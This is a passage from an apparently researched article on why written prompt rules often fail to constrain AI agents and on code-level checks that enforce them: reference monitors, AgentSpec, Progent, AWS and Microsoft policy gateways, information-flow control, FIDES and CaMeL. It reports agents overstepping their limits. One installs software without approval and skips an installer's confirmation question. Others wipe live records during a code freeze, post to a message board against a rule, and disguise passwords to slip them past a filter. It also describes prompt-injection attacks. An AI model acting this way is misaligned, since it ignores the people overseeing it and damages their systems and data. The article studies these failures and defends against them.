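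Six hours after the recommendation, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", which meant "keep talking" in the laboratory's mix of English and Spanish. The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started the installation in the same turn, without waiting for a response.

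The installer paused to ask for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the question. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and, when an authentication step failed, tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the operating system blocked. About twelve minutes in, the head of the laboratory noticed and told the agent to stop, which it did.

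The agent disregarded the stand-down message and the installer's question, but it could not overcome its lack of administrator rights. No software checked its other shell commands before they ran.

The laboratory's guidelines also conflicted. The agent was supposed to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking, and nothing established which instruction had priority. Neither instruction mentioned software installation. Cuadros and Maiga think the forwarded thread made the general encouragement outweigh the specific refusal. They acknowledge that a single case cannot separate this effect from the agent's earlier enthusiasm for the tool or from the freedom it had on the machine. Another limitation is that Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident. The logs nevertheless make the sequence of actions fairly certain, and they show how little it took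 for the agent to treat an earlier refusal as overturned. The agent could have resolved the ambiguity of "Continué" with one question.

### Steps that do not look like violations

An agent can also fail to recognize that a clear rule in its prompt applies to its next step. In ROGUE-AI's version of the Replit incident, the system prompt declares a code freeze. But programmers don't normally consider running tests a change, and nothing in the test command shows that it affects the live database. An agent could therefore run the tests believing it was respecting the freeze.

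Something similar may have happened at Meta in March 2026. According to Futurism, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without his approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they weren't authorised to view. Meta said that no user data was mishandled and stressed that the agent had made no technical changes. The published accounts mention no rule against posting, so this isn't a clear case of disobedience. But a rule that covered only technical changes would not have prohibited the post that led to the exposure.

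More emphatic wording doesn't help much if the agent has missed the connection. Wang and colleagues tested this in their ROGUE-AI research by changing one element of a rebuilt incident at a time. They ran each of five models on the 7 to 11 rebuilds where it had caused harm most consistently, with three to five sessions for each change.

| Change to the rebuilt incident | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
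|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Note naming the hazard only | 58–82% |
| Note naming the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note was a warning that the tests would drop the production database. It made clear that an existing rule applied to the action, without adding a new prohibition. A neutral note of the same length had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the warning's content rather than from the interruption.

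The comparison with the restated rule is less exact because the researchers could restate a rule only in rebuilds that included one. When they reran the harmful step, repeating the rule in the user's message at least halved the harm in 32 of 208 sessions. This happened in 13 of Sonnet 4.6's 34 sessions and in none of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49.

Someone can write a hazard note only if they know about the hazard in advance. The researchers did because they had built it. The note is also still text, so it cannot stop the agent from acting. For some models, harm continued in more than half of sessions after the agent had read exactly what the next step would destroy.

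In their rebuild of the Hugging Face message board, the researchers also added a rule against messaging other workers, which put posting clearly outside the agents' scope. Of the 50 agents that lacked the key they needed, 39 posted anyway. In the earlier run without the rule, 11 of 35 had posted. The increase can't be attributed to the rule, because the run with the rule also included a sentence about scoring, which could have put more pressure on the agents to finish.

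### Why rare failures add up

Even a rule that works nearly every time can fail across many runs. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run doesn't change the probabilities for any other. The chance of at least one violation in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs, the chance that it never breaks the rule in 1,000 runs is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the operator would need an agent that broke the rule about once in 100,000 runs.

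It is hard to verify that a rule is this reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent runs without a violation. An agent that breaks a rule half the time has a one in eight chance of never breaking it in three runs, a common number in the experiments described here.

The independence assumption matters because real failures cluster. Wang and colleagues ran 15 of their rebuilt incidents repeatedly with GPT-5.6-luna. The model caused harm in all 30 sessions of some incidents and in none of the 60 sessions of others. When results depend this heavily on the setting, repeating a task in the same setting adds less new risk than the formula assumes.

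Suppose that one workplace in a hundred has a setup in which an agent breaks the rule 10% of the time, and that the agent never breaks it anywhere else. The average failure rate is still 0.1%. A company that runs the agent 1,000 times in its own workplace now has only about a 1% chance of seeing any violation, instead of the 63% chance it would have if the rate were 0.1% in every workplace. But if the company has the setup that causes violations, it should expect about 100 of them.

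If each run takes place in a different, randomly chosen workplace, the 63% figure applies again, so it is a better guide for a developer whose agent works in thousands of different settings than for a customer who repeats one task. The formula also doesn't account for failures that spread directly between agents that communicate, as happened on the Hugging Face message board.

### What prompt rules can do

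Prompt rules can still work. In Chen's comparison without compaction, all seven models followed every rule they could see. The scenarios were short, each with a clear rule and a single request that plainly broke it. These conditions are nearly ideal, but many everyday instructions are just as simple.

Models also differ in how well they follow rules. ROGUE-AI includes eight rebuilds of incidents in which an agent had broken an explicit rule. GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol caused no harm in any of them, while the other three models caused harm in 23% to 30% of sessions. GPT-5.6-luna also never wiped the live records in 60 repeated sessions of the Replit rebuild. The newest Claude models' refusals in Kanchi's experiments also suggest that some models follow rules better than others.

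Commercial coding agents have also done well in this scenario. Wang and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the rebuilt freeze three times each. Both asked for permission, and neither deleted anything. Sonnet 4.6 had wiped the records in one of three sessions in the researchers' simpler harness, so Claude Code's own instructions and tools may have helped, but the samples are too small to be sure.

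In another rebuild, the user's files were in iCloud and the computer held only empty placeholders. The same two products failed in every session. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. The copies had passed the user's own check, so the agents had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. A reminder to be careful would probably not have saved the files.

In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that organisations should use deterministic controls wherever they can but should not dismiss system prompts and model guardrails. "They can provide defence in depth," he writes, meaning that one layer may catch what another misses. His optimism came partly from the Anthropic research model that stopped by itself, but Anthropic's later reruns weakened that example. The general argument still holds, because a rule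 that prevents most violations leaves fewer for the other layers to catch.

Prompts can also express wishes that nobody could write as code. Yue wanted her assistant to judge which emails were worth keeping, and she could explain that only in ordinary language. Her requirement that it wait for approval was much simpler, and the harness could have enforced it by letting the agent list and read emails but withholding the delete tool until she agreed.

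## Checks in code on each tool call

Withholding a delete tool until the user agrees is one of the simplest checks a harness can make. Checking most rules takes more information, such as whose booking an agent is about to cancel. A reference monitor can look that up before the tool runs and block the call if the rule forbids it. The monitor is ordinary code, so its result doesn't depend on whether compaction removed the rule from the model's context or how much weight the model gave it.

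### From a proposed call to a verdict

Consider an airline's customer-service agent. A passenger has flown to Madrid and now asks the agent to cancel her whole return ticket, which the airline doesn't allow once a customer has used any part of it. The model emits a call to the cancellation function with the ticket number as its argument. Before running the function, the harness gives the reference monitor the name of the tool, its arguments, the identity of the customer and access to the current booking records. The monitor then applies a rule like this:

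```
check_cancel(call, session, bookings):
    ticket = bookings.find(call.ticket_id)

    if ticket is missing or ticket.owner != session.customer:
        refuse: "This customer has no ticket with that number."

    if the customer has flown any part of ticket:
        refuse: "The customer has used part of this ticket, so the
                 airline will not cancel it. Offer a transfer to staff."

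    if the customer has not confirmed cancelling this ticket:
        ask: show the customer a confirmation button

    allow
```

The call passes the first test because the passenger owns the ticket, but it fails the second, so the cancellation function never runs. The harness adds the refusal message to the prompt like any other tool output, and the model can then explain the problem to her or offer the transfer. If she had not yet flown, the monitor would have held the call until she pressed the button. Requiring a button press prevents the model from treating a vague reply as consent, as the Cincinnati agent did with "continué".

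The first message is the same whether the ticket doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, so that an agent can't learn which ticket numbers are real by trying to cancel them.

The customer's identity has to come from her login, not from the model. In their airline experiments, Hong and colleagues added a user ID to the arguments of the cancellation function and compared it with the ticket's owner. But the model fills in that argument, so an agent that had seen the owner's ID could enter it and pass the check, unless something else confirmed who the customer was. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which explains the company's own commercial product, describes a safer design. The user's identity and customer status come from a signed login token that the model can't alter, and only the order details come from the tool call.

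Even then, some arguments are safer to check than others. One of AWS's sample rules allows refunds under $500. The model supplies the amount, but the tool pays out exactly that amount, so the check limits the actual refund. Another sample rule refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which the model also supplies in the tool call. A model that supplied the wrong date could get an old order refunded, unless the refund tool looked up the real date. A monitor should look up any fact that the agent could misreport.

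### What the check guarantees

If the check works, the cancellation function never runs on a ticket that the rule excludes, however often the model tries to call it. This prevents the rare failures that add up over many runs when the rule is only in the prompt.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through the check. If the airline also gave its agent a general tool for editing the bookings database, the agent could mark a ticket as cancelled without calling the cancellation function. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents could alter the software that ran their commands. AWS puts its check outside the agent and the tools, partly because companies struggle to audit rules scattered across many programs. But the check covers only calls that pass through AWS's gateway.

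The records must also be accurate. If the airline doesn't mark a flight as flown until an hour after landing, a passenger could cancel her ticket in mid-air. A booking can also change between the check and the cancellation, so the software should do both in a single database operation.

Finally, the rule has to be right, because a monitor enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. In an AWS example, a programmer wants to allow refunds for gold and platinum customers, but writes a rule that the customer's tier must be gold *and* platinum. No customer can be both, so the rule blocks every refund. Even a correct rule can leave some harm possible. The airline's check, for example, would let an agent cancel the wrong one of a passenger's own tickets if she pressed the button without reading it.

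### Rules that nobody has written down

Code can enforce only exactly stated rules, and Hong and colleagues found that researchers seldom write them, even when testing agents for safety. They reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the security and safety of agents that use tools. In 49 (61%), the designers gave the agent no security or safety rule. In another 19 (24%), they gave it only a general goal, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". Seven had rules precise enough to check against a record of the agent's actions, and the other five were unclear.

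Without stated rules, an agent has to rely on common sense, and benchmark designers disagree about what that requires. In one benchmark for phone agents, the agent must always ask before sharing private information, while in another it must judge whether sharing is appropriate in the social setting. Hong and colleagues considered writing the missing rules themselves, but some benchmarks were inconsistent. In one sales task, the agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to answer whether a potential customer was "qualified". In another task from the same set, it was supposed to answer a nearly identical question, so no single rule could fit both.

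The 85% figure describes research practice better than business practice. An airline's real refund policy is probably much more exact than one a researcher invents for a test. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are only a proxy for what companies need.

Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents, which do a fixed range of jobs, had precise rules that applied to every task, compared with none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents. An airline agent has a few tools, so a programmer can decide what must be true before each one runs. A coding assistant usually has a shell, which accepts almost any command, so the fact that the agent is using the shell is of little use to the monitor.

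The text of a command may not show its effects either. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, a check for deletion commands would have missed the test run that wiped the live records.

For a general-purpose agent, the right rule can also change with the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), whose system is discussed below, gives the example of an email-sending tool that an agent needs to send Alice an update but not to summarise unread messages. A permanent rule that allows every legitimate use is too loose for most tasks, and a rule that suits one task blocks other tasks.

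Someone could write new rules for each task, as in the only general-purpose benchmark with checkable rules. One of its rules requires the agent to get permission before clicking a "Create group" button on a particular website. Hong and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because users would have to write an exact policy before every request or rely on a model to write it, and the model might make mistakes.

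They recommend that companies use domain-specific agents where mistakes would have serious consequences. That makes sense for refunds and medical records. But the best evidence for code checks comes from these domain-specific agents, while most of the incidents described earlier involved agents with a shell or a web browser.

### How many stated rules code can enforce

To find out how many written rules a program could enforce, Hong and colleagues examined policies for three domain-specific agents. They took the policies for an airline agent and an in-car voice assistant from existing benchmarks. They had no policy for the third agent, which works with medical records, so they used AI models to draft one.

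| Agent | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks covered 88 of the 93 enforceable rules, or 95%. The most common type compared a call with stored data before running it, as in the airline example. This type alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline rules, 65% of the car rules and 47% of the medical rules. Other simple checks rejected output in the wrong format, made the user confirm an action, or replaced the model's wording with a fixed message. The remaining five rules, all medical, needed checks on the order of actions or the movement of data.

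The 74% figure rests partly on the researchers' judgement. They classed ten of the medical rules as enforceable without writing checks for them, because the checks needed specialist knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A medical expert could probably fill in the details. Without those ten, the total falls to 83 of 126, or 66%. The share is higher in the two policies that the researchers took from existing benchmarks, where code could enforce 59 of the 69 requirements, or 86%. None of these percentages measures how much risk the checks remove, because a rule about fog lights counts as much as a rule about medication.

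The 33 requirements that code could not enforce were of four kinds.

- **Style.** A medical assistant may have to keep a neutral tone and avoid offering medical judgements.
- **Invented information.** The airline agent must not tell customers anything that did not come from them or from its tools. Code can easily check a ticket number against a database, but not whether a sentence of free text has support.
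- **Conversational procedure.** The airline agent must ask for the passenger's details before the trip details. Both steps happen in conversation, so there may be no tool call to check.
- **Common sense.** An example is the airline's rule, mentioned earlier, about customers who "explicitly" ask for compensation.

Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can enforce. For the booking procedure, they could divide the work between two agents and start the second only after the first has collected the passenger's details. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the payment tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This is easy to program, but a passenger who asked for her money back would get nothing until she replied with that exact word. The airline would have to decide whether that is better than having a model occasionally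 pay the wrong person.

### Do checks stop agents from finishing their work?

A common objection to guardrails is that they block legitimate steps as well as harmful ones, and so make an agent less useful. Hong and colleagues tested this by running agents on the same three sets of tasks twice, once with the checks enforced and once with the checks only recording which calls they would have refused. The prompt included the full policy both times.

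The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference in completion at least as large as the observed one if the checks had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Broke a rule, prompt only | Completed, prompt only | Completed, with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
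| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, generic web requests | 300 | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Medical, hostile users, eight specific tools | 50 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured | – |
| Medical, hostile users, generic web requests | 50 | 78% | Not measured | Not measured | – |

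Agents broke an enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks when the policy was only in the prompt, and in none when the software also checked each tool call. The checks were designed to refuse any call that breaks a rule, so the zero isn't evidence that the rules were well chosen.

The violation rates also include some doubtful cases. A few tools did not originally take all the information a check needed, so the researchers paused the agent, rewound it and asked for the missing detail. If the agent couldn't provide it, they counted the task as a violation. Some of these agents may have tried something that was allowed without first establishing that it was.

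Completion rose in every comparison, but the gain was clear only for the in-car agent and for the medical agent with specific tools. Both airline gains could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the medical agent with checks and the one that wrote its own web requests. With only 50 airline tasks, the test would probably have missed a modest rise or fall in completion. The results support the claim that well-designed checks need not make these agents less useful, but they don't establish that checks generally improve agents' performance.

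Hong and colleagues think the refusal messages explain the gains. Without a check, an agent that chooses the wrong action carries it out and finishes with the wrong result. A refusal message shows the agent which requirement it broke, so it can try something else. Part of the airline gain may also come from the scoring, because some simulated customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids, and refusing them is part of completing the task correctly. Scoring can't explain the medical gain, because none of the 300 ordinary medical tasks gave the agent a reason to break a rule.

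The medical results also suggest that giving agents narrower tools helps, even without added checks. Replacing generic web requests with eight specific functions reduced rule-breaking from 39% to 23% of tasks, although completion fell from 64% to 59%.

### AgentSpec

Programmers can write such checks in any language, but a dedicated policy language keeps the rules together in a form that other people can review. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe one in which each rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example covers money transfers:

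```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When an agent proposes a transfer to someone who isn't a verified family member, the software pauses and asks the user to approve it. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. The last option gives the decision back to a model, so a rule that uses it is not fully symbolic.

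Writing the condition is most of the work. A programmer has to write `is_to_family_member` as an ordinary Python function. The user may know several people called Bob, so the rule's reliability depends on how well the function tells them apart.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun first tested AgentSpec on a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions. They report that their hand-written rules caught more than 90% of unsafe executions, but their published results add up to a lower figure. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the researchers found that the code lacked the flaw the agent had been told to write. They probably excluded those categories from their total. When they inspected the 333 flagged programs, they judged 58 of them, about one in six, harmless and let them run.

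They also tested an agent that controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water over a laptop. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Critics of guardrails expect such a drop, though Hong and colleagues did not find one.

The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of danger that the tests contained. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can stop hazards its users know about. They are little evidence of whether it can stop actions nobody anticipated, which matter more when agents reach goals by unintended means.

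Having a model write the rules did not solve that problem. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. For the coding agent, the rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some of the failures involved sensitive files that the examples had not mentioned. For the robot, 96% of the actions the rules blocked were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of unsafe actions. They missed a kettle full of wine on a stove, for example. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

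Speed was not a problem. Evaluating a condition took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose tasks took 25 seconds on average.

### Progent

Progent deals with the changing needs of general-purpose agents by writing a new policy for each task. In the example that Shi and colleagues use, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email lists for the week. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of the rules for this task is, in simplified form:

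```
allow send_slack_msg
when to == "alice"
fallback: return an error message
```

Here "alice" is the user's own Slack account, the only one the agent is allowed to message. Other rules let the agent search for the email, read 20 recent messages and look up the account name. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. If one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent might try to obey, but Progent would block the call because no rule allows sending email. Progent also supports rules that forbid calls, and it applies these before the rules that allow them.

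A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside data. At that stage, the policy allows the agent only to search for Alice's email. After each step, the model can propose changes to the policy, such as adding Slack once the email mentions it. However, a planted instruction could cause the model to add permissions the task doesn't need.

Progent handles this by checking whether a change adds any permission. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. The software automatically accepts a new policy $P'$ only if

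$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

so every call that the new policy allows was already allowed. Restricting Slack messages to one recipient meets this condition. Adding an email tool does not, so the change needs approval. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, makes the comparison. The model can suggest extra permissions, but it can't grant them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and email, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the Agent Security Bench, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

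Those tests automatically approved every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user. The limit on new permissions therefore had no effect, and the low attack rates mainly measure how well a model can write policies. With only the first policy and no updates, the attack rate on AgentDojo was already down to 2.5%. When people reviewed the first policy and every proposed expansion, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed that reviewers understood security and would refuse suspicious requests. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which would make careful review more practical.

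*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It also warns that malicious tool results could cause an update that relaxes the rules. The solver stops this happening silently, but a user who approves the change still lets the attack through.

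Progent was built to resist prompt injection, and one of its defaults looks less suitable for agents that use unintended means. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This is useful advice if the agent has briefly followed a planted instruction, but if the task has no legitimate solution, it encourages the agent to search for another route, as agents did before many of the incidents described earlier. Progent can instead stop the agent or notify the user, and either would be better in that case. The airline's message gives the agent a similar alternative by offering a transfer to staff.

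### What happens to an action no rule covers

AgentSpec lets an action go ahead unless a rule stops it, while Progent blocks an action unless a rule allows it. The difference matters because people seldom anticipate unintended means. In the earlier case, where a user let an agent consult a programming forum, AgentSpec would have blocked the agent's post only if someone had written a rule against posting. A Progent policy that allowed the agent to read the forum would have blocked the post even with no rule about posting.

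Refusing by default also blocks legitimate steps that nobody foresaw, and each one then needs approval or a better policy. How many steps are blocked this way depends partly on how precise the rules are. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools before the agent starts. The other defence completed fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks, because it could only allow a tool for every purpose or for none.

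AgentSpec is better suited to rules about the state of the world because its conditions can run any Python code. A condition could look up whether a passenger has flown. Progent's conditions can examine only the arguments of a call. To enforce the airline's rule, Progent would need a list of the ticket numbers that the agent may cancel, and a person or program would have to keep that list correct. However, this limitation lets a solver determine whether one Progent policy allows more than another, which nobody can do reliably for arbitrary Python code.

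The tests of AgentSpec and Progent didn't directly measure whether agents reach goals by unintended means. AgentSpec's tests gave agents dangerous instructions, and in Progent's tests the agents encountered planted instructions. An agent that overreaches in pursuit of its user's goal may misuse a tool that its task requires, and a list of permitted tools can't prevent that unless its rules also restrict how the agent uses each tool.

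### Products released in 2026

Companies can now buy or download software that checks tool calls in this way. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one such product in March. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and, once a company attaches a policy, refuses any tool call that the policy doesn't permit. Companies write the rules in Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, or describe them in English for a language model to translate.

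Translation can introduce errors, so the product also analyses the resulting rules mathematically. It looks for rules that can never apply, rules that allow everything, and rules that conflict. In one of AWS's examples, one rule lets gold customers get refunds below $100, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. A prohibition overrides a permission in Cedar, so a gold customer can't get a refund at all.

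The analysis can also catch changes that do the opposite of what they seem to do. Suppose a shop excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts, and an employee changes the exclusion to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The longer condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The software reports that the new policy is more permissive, but it can't determine whether the employee intended that.

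The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the policy would always refuse. This may reduce attempts to take forbidden actions. In Kanchi's experiments, models almost never acted against the other agent unless the prompt listed the action. If a model guesses the name of a hidden tool, the gateway still refuses the call.

In June, AWS added detection of prompt injection and sensitive data to the same product (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). According to the product's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule can now use a score from one of these detectors. The rule applies its threshold consistently, but the score can be wrong, so such a rule doesn't provide the same guarantee as a check on a ticket's owner.

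Microsoft (2026) released a free alternative, the Agent Governance Toolkit, on April 2. It can allow a call, refuse it or require approval, and Microsoft reports that a typical decision takes less than a millisecond. Microsoft's *Securing MCP: A Control Plane for Agent Tool Execution* reports that in an internal test, agents with safety rules only in their prompts broke those rules in about 27% of the adversarial cases. This falls within the range that Hong and colleagues found, but the test had only 45 such cases, and Microsoft chose them to represent known security risks, not everyday work.

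As of April, the toolkit checked each call separately and could not detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls. For example, a company might reasonably let an agent read customer records and send email. The agent could then email the records to a stranger, and a monitor that checked each call alone would approve both calls.

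## Rules about where data may go and in what order actions may run

Suppose a manager, Ruth, is allowed to open the salary file and email any colleague. If a monitor checks each of her agent's calls separately, the agent can read the file and then email the salaries to Lena, a designer.

To catch this, a monitor has to keep a record of earlier calls, which it can use to follow data from one call to the next or to enforce a required order of calls. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements that Hong and colleagues found called for either method, so companies may seldom need them. But one of those five prohibited using any tool before the user has logged in, and breaking a rule like that can have serious consequences.

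### Labels and the salary file

*Information-flow control*, an idea from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data may go. The Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two labels. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, such as a company database, or an untrusted one, such as a public web page.

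When software combines several pieces of data, the result takes the most restrictive label of its inputs. Let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read $x$. If $y$ is derived from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n),$$

so only people who may read every input may read the result. For integrity, a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The monitor lets the agent send a message $m$ to a set of recipients $T$ only if

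$$T \subseteq R(m).$$

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output. The cautious approach is to assume that all of them did and give the output the combined label of everything in the prompt.

Now suppose that only Ruth and Omar, the finance director, may read the salary file. The agent makes three calls:

| Call | Who may read the result | Who may read what the model writes next |
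|---|---|---|
| Read the office calendar | All staff | All staff |
| Read the salary file | Ruth and Omar | Ruth and Omar |
| Email Lena | – | The monitor refuses the call |

By the third call, $R(m)$ contains only Ruth and Omar, the overlap between "all staff" and "Ruth and Omar". Lena isn't in that set, so the email to her doesn't go out, though the same email to Omar would.

Rewording the figures wouldn't help the agent, because the label depends on what the model has read, not on what the email looks like. In Irregular's simulated company, by contrast, two agents got passwords past a filter by disguising them in the text.

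### When everything the agent reads restricts what it writes

The monitor would also block an email telling Lena only that the office closes on Friday. The email contains nothing from the salary file, but the model read that file before writing it. This over-labelling gets worse as a task goes on. Each new document can shrink the set of permitted readers, and *APPA* (2026) includes a formal proof that the basic rule never enlarges it. Integrity labels have the same problem. If an agent may take important actions only on trusted data, reading one web page can block every important action for the rest of the session.

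One remedy is to label smaller pieces of data, for example by giving an email's subject and sender separate labels. This doesn't help once the model has read both pieces. A second remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and apply only their labels. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), one such method agreed with strict tracking in at least 85% of cases and restricted considerably less data. But it loses strict tracking's guarantee because the estimate can miss an input that influenced the output.

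The third remedy is *declassification*, a deliberate decision to relax a label. Ruth might confirm, for example, that the message about Friday contains no salaries. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems of different sizes and layouts to see how far good design could reduce the need for declassification. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but none could prevent the loss entirely. A person or a program therefore has to decide when a label can safely be relaxed, and a wrong decision lets the data out.

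### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, tries to avoid the problem by keeping restrictive data out of the model's prompt. When a tool returns data that would tighten the current label, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass that name to another tool. Software then fills in the contents and checks their label before running the call.

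In Ruth's case, the agent could email the salary file to Omar without the figures entering the model's prompt. It could then write to Lena about Friday, because the prompt would still contain only material that all staff may read.

When a task requires reading the hidden text, FIDES can send the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The main model has the quarantined model check for a proposal and restricts its reply to yes or no. The main model can safely read that reply, since one word leaves little room for planted instructions. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause a false entry, but couldn't use the email to make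 the agent start a bank transfer.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o without checks carried out 152 attacks. FIDES with its checks switched off carried out 21, because the model sometimes opened a variable and followed instructions it found there. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's scorer counted three, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that they were scoring errors.

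The checks had a large cost in completed tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

On average across the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them. FIDES completed about 50% under the same rules, so hiding data recovered only part of the loss. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better and raised completion in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some of the losses were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids.

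A company might not achieve as good a security result, for two reasons. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks would come from. They also didn't test the restriction to yes-or-no answers, as most tasks didn't need it.

### CaMeL

In FIDES, the model still chooses its next step as results arrive. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, makes the main model write the whole plan first. That model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data the tools will return. It writes a short program, which ordinary software then runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example, here slightly simplified:

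```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = ask_quarantined_model("Extract Bob's email", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The quarantined model again has no tools. An attacker who posts in the channel may be able to change the value of `email`, but can't add a fourth line that forwards the user's inbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add new branches. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to systems with several agents, because one agent can pass untrusted text to another as if it were a user's request.

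A fixed plan doesn't stop the attacker from substituting a false address for Bob's. CaMeL therefore records the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks them against a policy before each tool call. A policy could refuse any address from an untrusted channel, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, since software can't tell the real address from a planted one.

A plan can also reveal data without copying it. If the agent emails Lena the word "Congratulations" only when her salary has gone up, she can infer the raise from receiving the email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not stop such indirect flows in general. *SPA* (2026), a later system that also checks a plan before running it, gives each step the label of whatever data determined whether the step would run, so the email to Lena would carry the salary file's label.

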